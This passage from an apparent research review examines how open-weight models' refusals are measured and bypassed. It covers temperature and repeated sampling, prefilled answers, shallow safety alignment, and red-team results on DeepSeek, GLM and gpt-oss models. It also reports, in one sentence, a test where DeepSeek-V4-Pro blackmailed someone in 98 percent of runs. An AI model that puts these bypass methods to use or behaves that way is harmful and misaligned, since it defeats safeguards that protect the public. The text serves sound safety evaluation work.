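The average could stay flat because a higher temperature had opposite effects on different requests. It lowered the chance of a harmful answer for many requests, but it moved more requests from practically no chance to a small one, and a small chance per try can become a large chance over 49 tries. Most of the effect in the 2023 study therefore seems to come from combining random settings with many tries, and little from any setting alone.

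Repeating a plain request can work nearly as well as a jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B each of 160 plain requests 50 times at temperature 2.0, and 83 percent of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study by other researchers, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had an 88 percent success rate on that model, though with a different judge. Both figures probably overstate the harm, since many of the 160 requests were fairly innocent, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps.

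*SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 reasoning models and varied the decoding settings on two from DeepSeek's R1 series, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Safety fell as temperature rose. All five of the 7B model's answers were safe for 30 percent of requests at the lowest temperature, and for less than 20 percent at a temperature of 1.2. Changing top-p and top-k had no significant effect.

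The same study shows how much the counting rule alone can change a result. The table gives percentages for 60 requests from StrongReject, a set of requests that break usage policies. The model answered each request five times at its default settings, and the judge looked at both the reasoning text and the final answer.

| Model | Safe answers | Requests with mostly safe answers | Requests with only safe answers |
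|---|---|---|---|
| R1 8B | 47.7 | 48.3 | 18.3 |
| Kimi k1.5 | 72.7 | 76.7 | 41.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 88.0 | 91.7 | 76.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.7 | 98.3 | 78.3 |

From these data, a developer could truthfully report that DeepSeek-R1 was usually safe on 98 percent of requests, or that it gave at least one unsafe answer to 22 percent of them.

### Refusals that change from try to try

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how often a model changes its response to the same request. Larsen put 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Each model answered every request five times at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1.0, using a different random seed (the number that starts the random draws) each time. Another model labelled the 70,080 answers as refusal, partial compliance or compliance.

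Between 18 and 28 percent of requests, depending on the model, had at least one change of label across their 20 answers. Among answers sampled at the same temperature, the average share of requests with a change rose from 7.8 percent at temperature 0 to 19.4 percent at temperature 1.0. Some of these changes were between refusal and partial compliance. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the share of requests with a change across all 20 answers fell from 24.9 to 11.4 percent.

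Some labels changed even at temperature 0, where repeated answers should be identical. Llama 3.1 8B gave exactly the same text with all five seeds for 73.4 percent of requests, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6 percent. Larsen suspects that tiny rounding differences in the graphics processors caused the variation in text. Some labels also changed because the judge sometimes labeled identical answers differently. So testing at temperature 0 doesn't guarantee that a second tester will get the same result.

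Although refusals were least stable at temperature 1.0, full compliance was also least common there, at 3.0 percent. Larsen suggests that some of the high-temperature answers may have been too incoherent to count as help. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) reports the opposite trend. Jailbreaks succeeded more often on most models as the temperature rose from 0 to 1.0, with large differences between models. A developer who has tested at one temperature can't assume that average compliance will rise or fall at another.

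Larsen recommends at least three answers per request, and more at high temperatures, so that the majority label will match the one from a larger sample. That is sensible for describing what an ordinary user will see, but a majority vote discards the rare compliant answer that an attacker wants.

He also estimated how many tries it would take to get a model to comply. Only 454 of 3,504 combinations of request and model produced any compliance. Among those, the median expected number of tries was two, and for 69 percent it was five or fewer. Twenty tries would usually miss a request that succeeds one time in a hundred, so the median describes the easy cases.

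### The disagreement over top-p and top-k

The finding in *SafeChain* that top-p and top-k hardly matter did not hold everywhere. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced PreSafe, a method that trains reasoning models to refuse harmful requests before they write any reasoning. In an appendix, they varied the decoding settings on two models trained this way, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Attack success rose with temperature, top-p and top-k. Temperature had the largest effect, with a sharp rise above 0.8 on WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak prompts modelled on real users' tactics. Top-p and top-k had milder effects, though safety still got worse at very high values.

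This also limits what the paper's main results show. Chen and colleagues measured them at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95, where attacks on the 7B model succeeded for 5.4 percent of StrongReject requests and 18.8 percent of WildJailbreak requests. Those rates don't cover a self-hoster who changes either setting. The appendix results aren't exact replacements, because a different judge scored them and the two judges differed by around 10 percent.

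The two studies may disagree because their models started from different levels of safety. The two *SafeChain* models gave unsafe answers to StrongReject requests more than half the time, so harmful continuations must often have been likely, and cutting off unlikely tokens would not remove them. The PreSafe models refused nearly all requests of the same kind, so their harmful continuations would mostly begin with unlikely tokens, which a strict top-p removes and a loose one keeps, as in the two-token example. Neither group tested this explanation.

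The measured effect of decoding settings also depends on how answers are counted. In the Llama 2 experiment, top-p and top-k made little difference to single answers but a clear difference to the best of 49. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2025) tests whether any sufficiently likely harmful answer exists under given settings. With a top-k of 10, there are 10^20 possible 20-token answers, too many to check, so the program first draws some random samples and then follows the less likely branches that look most promising. By this standard, seemingly small changes in decoding could make a model far more vulnerable.

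### Newer models at high temperature

Howard and colleagues tested more recent models, including Qwen3.8 27B and three from the Gemma 4 family, on 2,650 harmful and harmless prompts. They recorded which prompts each model refused with greedy decoding, then drew ten answers to each refused prompt at three temperatures and checked whether the model still refused. At temperature 2.0, an average of 91.9 percent of individual answers were still refusals. The table shows the percentage of refused prompts for which at least one of the ten answers was a coherent non-refusal.

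| Model | Temperature 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.2 | 21.7 | 25.1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 10.9 | 14.9 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 14.2 | 18.6 | 28.4 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 10.5 | 15.8 | 20.3 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 16.9 | 25.8 | 38.2 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 6.8 | 10.1 | 14.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2 | 5.9 | 15.6 |

Every model got worse at each step. These rates don't measure how often the models gave harmful help, because the models had also refused some harmless prompts, the answers stopped after 128 tokens, and an answer that isn't a refusal can still be useless. The newer models also ran with their reasoning turned off.

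The Llama row depends on which cutting rule the researchers chose. With Meta's default top-p of 0.9, 70.5 percent of Llama's answers were degenerate text at temperature 1.5, and nearly all were at 2.0. Howard and colleagues switched to p-less sampling, a newer rule that adapts to the probabilities at each step, and it kept the text coherent. A tester who had kept the default would have found very little harm at temperature 2.0 and might have concluded that high temperatures were safe, even though anyone who hosts the model themselves can switch rules as the researchers did.

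### Predicting the result of many tries

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^n gives the chance that a single request succeeds at least once in n tries. Putting in an average success rate from a test with one try per request usually overstates the risk, because requests differ in how often they succeed. At temperature 2.0, Qwen2.5 7B gave coherent non-refusals in 6.2 percent of single answers to harmful prompts that it refused under greedy decoding. The formula would predict at least one non-refusal in ten tries for 47 percent of prompts. The actual figure, for nearly the same prompts, was 25 percent, because some prompts produced non-refusals repeatedly while most produced none.

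Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, offer a better estimate. They assume that the success chances of different requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. If ASR@n is the share of requests that succeed at least once in n tries, then for large N

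ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n / N)^α

A small α means that many requests have a close to zero chance of succeeding on each try, so the share that succeed rises slowly with extra tries. Suppose half of all requests succeed within 100 tries. With α = 0.5, about 84 percent would succeed within 1,000 tries, but with α = 0.1 only about 60 percent would. The researchers estimate α from the number of successes per request in the smaller test. Using 100 tries per request, they predicted the results of 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler baseline.

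The value of α is specific to one combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests, so a developer can't reuse it after changing any of these. The ranking of two attacks can also reverse as the number of tries grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that one method was less successful than another in a single try but more successful by the fifteenth.

More tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, then after 50 tries per request it will report a success for about 39 percent of requests, even if the model never complied. A tester who counts a request as a success when any try is flagged should therefore check the flagged answers by hand or with a second judge.

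### Defences in the decoding software

Some defences change how the software picks tokens. Howard and colleagues designed one for services whose users want the varied output that high temperatures give. The software first decodes a few tokens greedily. If they match the opening of a known refusal, the software continues greedily and normally returns the refusal. Otherwise it discards those tokens and samples at the high temperature. At temperature 2.0, this raised the share of preserved refusals from 91.9 to 98.3 percent and increased typical response times for other prompts by 2 to 4 percent. The defence doesn't help with harmful requests that the model already answers under greedy decoding.

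An older method, SafeDecoding, uses a second, safety-trained model to adjust the first two tokens of a response. Howard and colleagues compared it with their own method on Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 2.0. The model refused 93.4 percent of the harmful WildJailbreak prompts with SafeDecoding, compared with 75.7 percent with their method. But on another test set, JailbreakBench, it answered only 33.9 percent of the harmless prompts with SafeDecoding, compared with 86.4 percent with their method.

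Both of these, like the defence that Leong and colleagues tested, run in the inference software, which a provider controls but a self-hoster can replace. They can therefore support a claim about a hosted service but not about the weights. A provider can also cap the temperature, limit the number of requests and notice when someone sends the same one fifty times, whereas a self-hoster's extra tries are limited only by computing time. Someone with the weights can also use a second model to shift the next-token probabilities towards harmful answers.

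Developers need to report a refusal rate with the temperature, number of tries and counting rule, along with any top-p or top-k setting or decoding defence in use. In Howard and colleagues' test, Gemma 4 E4B refused 1,310 prompts under greedy decoding, so its refusal rate on those prompts was 100 percent. At temperature 1.0, about 94 percent of single answers to the same prompts were refusals. When each prompt was tried ten times at temperature 2.0, the model gave no coherent non-refusal for only 62 percent of them.

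## Prefilled answers

High temperatures and repeated tries make a model more likely to skip the opening words of a refusal and give a harmful answer. With a prefill, the user writes the opening of the answer, so those words no longer depend on chance. Anyone at level 3 or above can do this with very little code.

### How a prefix changes the answer

Suppose the user writes the first k tokens, ŷ_1 to ŷ_k, of the answer to a request x. The model M's own contribution then starts with

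y_{k+1} ~ P_M(· | x, ŷ_1, …, ŷ_k)

Prefilling an answer with an agreement to help skips the point where training made a refusal most likely. It also makes a later refusal less likely, because answers that start this way rarely turn into refusals in the text that models learn from.

The chance of a harmful answer h to a prompt x is the product P(h_1 | x) × P(rest of h | x, h_1), where h_1 is the opening of h. Suppose safety training lowers the first factor to 0.001 but leaves the second at 0.9. In ordinary use the chance is 0.0009, and the model looks safe. If the user supplies h_1, only the second factor applies, and the chance rises to 0.9. How much harm a prefill does therefore depends on whether training lowered the second factor too.

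### Refusals a few tokens deep

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) reports that safety training changes a model's behaviour mainly over the first few tokens of its answer, and calls this "shallow safety alignment".

"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" tested 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and Gemma models on 330 harmful instructions. The Llama-2 chat model began 96.1 percent of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". To measure the effect of such phrases alone, the researchers started the answers of the base models, which have had no safety training, with refusal openings. The Llama-2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the instructions without a prefilled opening, but to only 2.1 percent with the most effective one. For the Gemma base model, the rate fell from 85.4 to 1.0 percent.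 Base models evidently tend to continue a refusal once it has begun, so safety training can produce good test results just by making the opening likely.

To check whether real training had taken this shortcut, the researchers compared each chat model with its base model along harmful answers that another model had written. At each position k they computed

D_KL(P_chat(· | x, y_1, …, y_{k−1}) ‖ P_base(· | x, y_1, …, y_{k−1}))

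The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how much two models' probabilities differ, and is zero when they are the same. Between the chat models and the base models, it was much higher for the first few tokens of a harmful answer than for later ones. Once a harmful answer had begun, the chat models continued it much as the base models would.

Qi and colleagues trace models' vulnerability to prefilled answers to how developers train them. People who write example answers for training don't write ones that begin harmfully and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its own answers, and a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces the harmful openings that would be penalised.

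Their remedy was to supply the missing examples. Each "safety recovery example" joins a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and a refusal r. The researchers trained the Llama-2 chat model further on 256 of these, mixed with ordinary requests x′ and the model's own earlier answers y′, to minimise

α × E[−log P(r | x, h_1, …, h_k)] + (1 − α) × E[−log P(y′ | x′)], with α = 0.2

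Half the time k was 0, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The table gives attack success rates in percent on the same 330 instructions.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Prefill of 10 tokens | 51.5 | 2.9 |
| Prefill of 20 tokens | 56.1 | 3.4 |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Optimised string added to the request | 36.5 | 18.4 |
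| Varied decoding settings | 54.9 | 11.3 |

The training made the model slightly less useful. In a comparison with an older OpenAI model, a judge preferred its answers 49.5 percent of the time, down from 51.8 percent. The last row is good evidence for the shallow-alignment account, since the training had nothing to do with decoding but still made the decoding attack less effective. But the longest prefill tested was 40 tokens, well within the range covered in training.

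### Later tests of the remedy

*Any-Depth Alignment* tested prefills beyond that range. The researchers took a version of Gemma-2 9B trained with recovery examples and gave it the first 500 tokens of harmful answers from four sets of requests. It refused to continue in 47 to 61 percent of cases, compared with 0 to 1.3 percent for the model without that training. The training did not make it refuse more harmless requests. Protection weakened steadily as the prefill got longer, and the researchers conclude that this kind of training only moves the point of failure deeper into the answer.

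Commercial models had the same problem. Claude Sonnet 4, which the researchers count as strongly deep-aligned, refused less than 25 percent of the time after 100 harmful tokens. OpenAI's gpt-oss refused less than 10 percent of the time after 25 tokens. These refusal rates may be somewhat low, because the researchers looked only for refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens, so a model that changed course without such a phrase counted as a failure. Short prefixes matter more for estimating misuse, because someone who can supply 500 tokens of a harmful answer already has part of what they want.

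Newer training methods get better results, though not on every model. Across four model families, the method in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) cut prefill success rates from 23–96 percent to 0.5–44 percent. The staged method in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 of the answer 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training did. Models trained this way also resisted prefills better, as the shallow-alignment account predicts.

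With reasoning models, an attacker can also put a prefix in the reasoning text that comes before the final answer. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) applies the recovery idea to this case. The researchers started models off with flawed reasoning and rewarded them for correcting it. When an attacker replaced the reasoning entirely, these models scored about 35 points higher on safety than models trained with the same kind of reinforcement learning but without flawed reasoning.

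How much these results show depends on which prefixes the testers used. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) used the same procedure to generate its training and test prefixes, so a good score shows that the model learned to resist that type of prefix, but it may not resist others. The same doubt applies to Jiang and colleagues' retrained Vicuna, which refused nearly all the attacks it had trained on. *INSEP* (2026) describes a more demanding test, in which the model trained on a pool of 86 openings and was tested on different ones.

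A defence against one attack may also do little against an easier one. To protect against users at level 5, some researchers harden open-weight models so that further training can't easily remove their refusals. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested two such defences with prefilling, which needs only level 3, and with direct editing of the weights, and found them susceptible. Reporting that a model "resists fine-tuning attacks" is therefore not a level 5 claim, because a level 5 user can also do everything a level 3 user can.

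### Fifty models and 23 strategies

In February 2026, Struppek and colleagues released what was then the largest test of prefilling, which they later presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They tested 50 open-weight models from six developers: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Moonshot AI, OpenAI and Z.ai. Their main test set, ClearHarm, contains 179 unambiguously harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

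The researchers defined 23 strategies for writing a prefix. For each request, they made five prefixes per strategy, or 115 in all. None of the strategies relied on knowledge of a particular model. They also sent each request 115 times with no prefix, to separate the effect of the prefix from that of repetition.

Two automatic judges graded the answers without seeing the prefixes. One scored how much each answer would help with the harmful request, and the other labelled each answer harmful or not. In the main results, an answer counted as a success only if the first judge scored it at least 0.8 out of 1 and the second labelled it harmful.

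Struppek and colleagues report two success rates. With five variants v of each strategy a, they are

ASR_best = max over a of (share of requests where some v of a succeeds)

ASR_any = share of requests where some v of some a succeeds

If one strategy works on half of the requests and another works on the other half, the best-strategy rate is 50 percent and the any-strategy rate is 100 percent. The best-strategy rate applies to an attacker who settles on a single method, and the any-strategy rate applies to one who keeps trying. The table gives percentages for six large models on ClearHarm, with two rows for gpt-oss-120b.

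| Model | 115 tries, no prefix | Best strategy | Any strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 update) | 83.2 | 96.1 | 99.4 |
| GLM-4.7 | 16.2 | 73.7 | 96.1 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 8.9 | 91.6 | 100 |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 7.3 | 87.2 | 97.2 |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6 | 32.4 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b, reasoning prefilled | 0.6 | 17.3 | 25.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b, final answer prefilled | 29.6 | 90.5 | 100 |

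Prefilling DeepSeek-R1 hardly matters to a persistent attacker, who could get harmful answers to 83 percent of the requests just by repeating them. Kimi-K2-Thinking, by contrast, resisted repetition well. Its developer could have published a reassuring result from 115 tries per request, yet some prefix worked on every request.

Qwen3-Next Thinking did best of the models whose reasoning stage has no separate row here, at 75 percent, but its worst case is higher. Without much work, the researchers wrote a prefix tailored to this model that succeeded on 54.8 percent of requests by itself, then raised this to 83.8 percent with a further adjustment.

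Averaged over the six models, the most effective prefilling strategy succeeded on 73.7 percent of requests, while one of the simplest succeeded on only 19.6 percent. A developer who tries a single simple prefix and finds that the model mostly refuses has therefore learned little about how well the model resists prefilling.

Larger models were no safer. In most families, the any-strategy rate was about the same at every size. The exception was the Qwen3-2507 Thinking series, where it rose from 69.8 percent at 4 billion parameters to 84.4 percent at 235 billion. A developer who tests a small model therefore can't assume that a larger one from the same family will be at least as robust.

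### Two results for gpt-oss-120b

The last two rows of the table use the same weights, requests, strategies and judges. When the researchers prefilled the reasoning stage, at least one strategy succeeded on 25 percent of requests. When they prefilled the final answer and the model did no reasoning first, the figure was 100 percent, and 99 percent for the smaller gpt-oss-20b.

The column without prefixes helps explain the gap. With its reasoning in place, gpt-oss-120b gave a harmful answer to 0.6 percent of requests in 115 tries. Without the reasoning, it did so for 29.6 percent, even though nobody had prefilled any of its answer. Much of this model's protection seems to come from reasoning about the request before it answers, and someone who runs the model can prevent that.

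A developer who had tested prefilling only at the reasoning stage could truthfully have written that gpt-oss-120b "withstood 23 prefill strategies on three quarters of harmful requests". Most readers would read this as a claim about prefilling in general, which would be badly wrong for self-hosted models because the user can prefill either stage. The claim would be honest if it named the stage tested and included the result for the other stage.

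Struppek and colleagues used harmless questions to test whether an attacker who skips the reasoning gets a much weaker model. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, gpt-oss-120b normally answered 96.2 percent correctly. Almost all of the strategies for prefilling its final answer lowered that score by 10 to 54 points. On GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, the model lost 14.8 points on average.

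But the loss was avoidable. A prefix tailored to gpt-oss-120b that left room for reasoning succeeded on 92.2 percent of harmful requests and lowered the model's scores by only 4.8 points on MATH-500 and 4.1 on GPQA Diamond. It also produced longer harmful answers. The Qwen3-Next models lost little or no math accuracy under most strategies, so a developer can't rely on prefilling to make a model less capable.

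### What counted as a success

The judges often disagreed. When the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b was prefilled, one judge found a harmful answer to 40 percent of the requests and the other to 84 percent. The published 25 percent is the share of requests for which both flagged the same answer. For Qwen3-Next Thinking, the judges flagged at least one of the 115 answers per request for 96 and 100 percent of requests, but both flagged the same answer for 75 percent.

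Requiring both judges to agree makes the main results fairly conservative. Even rare errors shared by both judges could add up over 115 answers per request, but the tests without prefixes reduce this concern. When Qwen3-Next Thinking gave 115 ordinary answers per request, both judges flagged an answer, rightly or wrongly, for only 0.6 percent of requests. The judges might still make more mistakes on prefilled answers, which look less like refusals. The researchers read some of the answers and found a few errors in both directions, but no sign that these changed the overall pattern.

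Some of the successful attacks would not be visible in a chat app that hides the model's reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3 models typically put the harmful content in their reasoning, and often then refused in the final answer. The researchers counted these cases as successes because the reasoning already contained organised instructions or working code. That is the right choice for a self-hosted model, because the user can read the reasoning. A company that hides the reasoning could reasonably count them differently, as long as it said so.

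The study is strong evidence that these models' refusals can be bypassed, but it doesn't measure how much the answers would help someone build a weapon, or how much they add to what a search engine would find. ClearHarm's requests are mostly general questions that take little reasoning, and the researchers didn't test specialised technical ones. They also didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct, which would have taken sensitive expertise. They expect most to be right because the same models are accurate on harmless questions. For gpt-oss-120b with its final answer prefilled, their mathematics results weaken that argument, although prefilling may impair factual recall less than problem solving.

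All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers ran compressed copies of some of the largest. Testers have since used prefills against the newer DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

### A comparison across 32 models

*What Matters For Safety Alignment?* came out a month earlier and studied some of the same questions with different methods. Li and colleagues compared text placed before the markers that open the model's turn with text placed after them. They tested 32 models from 13 families on five sets of harmful requests, and a single judge voted nine times on each answer. They used only a few prefixes per request, which were generated automatically and not tailored to the model.

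In the models' faster mode, with little or no reasoning, the stronger prefix multiplied the average attack success rate by 3.4. For ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, one attack success rate rose from 0.6 to 96.5 percent. The prefix raised the average by 41 points when it opened the answer, but the same text raised it by only 5 points at the end of the user's message. Resistance to persuasive requests at level 1 is therefore poor evidence of resistance at level 3.

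The two studies agree on several points. Li and colleagues also found that larger models were not generally safer, and in most families they were somewhat more vulnerable. The three models they ranked safest, the two gpt-oss models and Qwen3-Next Thinking, were also among the more resistant in the other study when it prefilled their reasoning. Li and colleagues also found that reasoning protects against prefills. On AdvBench, gpt-oss-120b gave harmful answers to 35.2 percent of prefilled requests when it did not reason and to none when it did.

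That 35.2 percent is far below the 100 percent in the other study, even though the model answered without reasoning in both. The studies used different requests and judges, but the gap is probably due mostly to the number of prefixes. One study gave the attacker a handful of generic prefixes and the other gave 115. A model card could report either figure as "attack success under prefilling", so readers also need the number and variety of prefixes to interpret it.

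Reasoning did not always help. Without any attack, four models that can run with reasoning on or off gave harmful output on 16.3 percent of requests in one test set with it on and 9.3 percent with it off. Some wrote harmful reasoning before refusing. Under the stronger prefixes, nine reasoning models produced harmful reasoning for 26.0 percent of requests and harmful final answers for 16.6 percent. They produced at least one of the two for 32.5 percent, so a tester who graded only the final answers would have reported about half of the failures.

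The researchers also attacked models through companies' APIs. The table gives the percentage of AdvBench requests that succeeded.

| Hosted model | Plain request | With prefix |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, text-completion interface | 40.6 | 93.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, prefix option | 1.7 | 59.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.8 | 83.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.5 | 75.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.5 | 7.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
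| GPT-5.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The low rates at the bottom have different explanations. Grok's service returned errors from a separate safety mechanism. Claude Sonnet 4.5 officially supported prefilling at the time and still mostly refused, which shows that a hosted model can accept prefills and resist simple ones. For GPT-5.2, the researchers reused the message format that works for Claude. If OpenAI's service treated the prefix as a finished earlier message and opened a new turn, the model never had a prefilled answer to continue, and the result is weak evidence about how its weights would respond to one.

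### Services that refuse prefills

Providers once promoted prefilling. In 2025, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended it for fixing the output format, skipping preambles and keeping a character consistent in role-play. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral all offered some form of prefilling in January 2026.

Anthropic has since withdrawn prefilling from its newer models. According to *Claude API errors*, Claude 4.6 and later models and Claude Mythos Preview reject any request that ends with a partly written answer. The *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* confirms this for Anthropic's most capable models. Customers who used prefills for formatting can instead use structured outputs, which hold answers to a given format, or put instructions in the system prompt.

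According to the same documentation, the API returns an error if a customer edits the reasoning in the model's latest message before sending it back, and on Fable 5.2 reasoning also becomes invalid when something earlier in the conversation has changed. Customers therefore can't easily insert their own text into the model's reasoning either. Google may have made a similar change to prefilling, but the evidence is a second-hand report in a manual from EvoLink, which resells access to Google's models. According to the manual, Gemini 3.5 and later return an error if the last message is the model's.

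A provider that enforces rules against prefilling can support its claims about the service with tests that don't include prefilling. The rules work because the provider's server checks each request before passing it to the model. They don't change the model's weights. Anthropic can rely on such rules because it doesn't release the weights of its Claude models.

A developer of an open-weight model could block prefilling on its own service in the same way, but anyone can download the model and run it with software that accepts prefills, or rent it from another host that does. Users can also run the model without defences that monitor the answer as it is written, including the one in *Any-Depth Alignment*, which kept refusal rates near 100 percent even after 2,500 harmful tokens. For downloadable weights, the developer can rely only on the safety behaviour trained into them, and the relevant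 figure is the any-strategy rate for the stage of the answer that is easiest to attack.

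## What red-team tests of released open-weight models show

Most of the studies discussed so far changed one setting at a time and measured the effect. Red-teamers instead act as attackers under controlled conditions and use whatever gets the model to misbehave. Government institutes, non-profits and companies published many such tests of open-weight models in 2026, on much larger models than the template studies used. Their headlines, such as "98–100 percent jailbroken" or "refused most malicious requests", often omit part of the configuration, and what the result means for someone who downloads the weights can depend on the missing part.

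### Three attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro

In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro for the research organisation FAR.AI. They used DeepSeek's official API to send the model requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. The model blocked every direct request. They then tried three classes of attack.

| Attack class | What the attacker controls | Access level | Attacker's time | Success rate |
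|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak | User message | 1 | 15 minutes | 100% |
| False claim of authority | User message, system prompt | 2 | 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Prefill | User message, system prompt, opening of the answer | 3 | 150 minutes | 99.6% |

Direct requests and the public jailbreak require the same access, so the rise in compliance from 0 to 100 percent comes entirely from 15 minutes of effort. The claim "DeepSeek-V4-Pro blocks harmful requests from people who can only type messages" would therefore be true only of people who ask once in plain words without first looking for a jailbreak.

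Someone had already written that jailbreak for the previous model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and shared it on social media. The same text worked on the new model across many different requests. A developer can check for this before release with very little effort by running the jailbreaks that circulate for its last model.

All three attacks went through DeepSeek's own service, so whatever protection the service had did not stop them. People who run their own copies can send the same text and should get at least the same success rate. DeepSeek could still block the public jailbreak on its API, but not on copies people have already downloaded.

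The write-up omits the number of requests, the number of tries per request and the grading method, but the rates are so close to 100 percent that only very large grading errors would change the conclusion. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so its answers were more than superficial compliance. The times are less certain because they come from professional testers. A beginner might need much longer than 150 minutes to devise a working prefill, though not to copy one.

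DeepSeek-V4-Pro looked safer than GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a test published in August. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) used it as a comparison model and tested it on a fixed set of StrongReject prompts. It scored 0.032 for harmful answers, on a scale from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), while GPT-4o scored 0.053 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.203. This result and FAR.AI's can both be right, because a fixed set of prompts shows how a model responds to those prompts, whereas the FAR.AI testers were looking for any attack that worked.

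The ranking also depends on the property tested. In a scenario Agarwal ran that gives the model an opportunity to blackmail someone, DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 98 percent of runs, compared with 13 percent for GPT-4o and none for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Quoting only one of these two tests could make DeepSeek-V4-Pro look like the best or the worst of the group.

Some official evaluations don't test whether models refuse harmful requests. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own servers in April, but measured only capability and cost. A few months earlier, it evaluated the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking for capability and political censorship. A developer could truthfully describe either model as "evaluated by the US government," but readers would learn nothing from that about whether the model refuses harmful requests.

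### Requests that don't state a malicious purpose

GLM-5.2 mostly refused overtly malicious hacking requests in CAISI's assessment, but it never refused in the ten tasks that required writing exploits. These tasks came from ExploitBench, which gives a model a vulnerable version of the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, together with the patch that fixes the flaw. The model then has to build the most powerful exploit it can. CAISI allowed up to 300 messages per task and recorded how many messages the model completed before it refused or a filter blocked it.

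Other testers also found that GLM-5.2 rarely refused such work. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks it was given by SaferAI, a non-profit. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes its tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro as "largely unimpeded by safeguards". DeepSeek's model occasionally refused, mainly in reverse engineering, but the testers got past this by repeating the request a few times. If a model refuses a task half the time, and the tries are independent, the chance that it refuses five times in a row is only about 3 percent.

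DeepSeek-V4-Pro blocked every direct request about cyberattacks in FAR.AI's test but did most of the hacking tasks in another test. This is probably because FAR.AI's requests were plainly harmful, while hacking tasks designed to measure skill often look like ordinary security work. CAISI stated the malicious purpose in its misuse requests because so many hacking tasks also have legitimate uses.

A claim about "safeguards" can easily confuse coverage with robustness. Coverage is the range of requests that a model refuses when asked plainly. Robustness is how hard it is to get the model to answer a request within that range. GLM-5.2 did fairly well on robustness in the hacking tests, but an attacker who wants an exploit does not need a jailbreak, because they can leave out the malicious purpose.

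However, wider coverage can lead a model to refuse more legitimate requests. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, point out that most people who ask for security help are developers, students and defenders. Their company, Scale AI, which sells red-teaming, grades the request separately from the answer. Under its rules, the same working vulnerability scanner is a medium-severity finding if the user wanted to check their own code and a critical one if the user named a target. Refusing a legitimate request is also a failure.

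A developer might reasonably decide that its model should help with exploits. A company that hosts its model can restrict that help to verified customers, but the developer of an open-weight model has to make one choice for everyone who downloads it, because it can't check who is using the model. If it chooses to allow the help, it can honestly claim only that the model "refuses hacking requests that state a malicious purpose, and assists with exploit development".

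These tests are also limited by their small numbers of requests. Even if ten tasks were a random sample of all exploit tasks, ten answers without a refusal would be compatible with a true refusal rate of up to 26 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level (solving (1 − r)^10 = 0.05 for the refusal rate r). The ten tasks weren't a random sample, since they all concerned the same piece of browser software. They are good evidence that the model will do this kind of work, but weaker evidence about hacking in general.

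### What the GLM-5.2 jailbreak results cover

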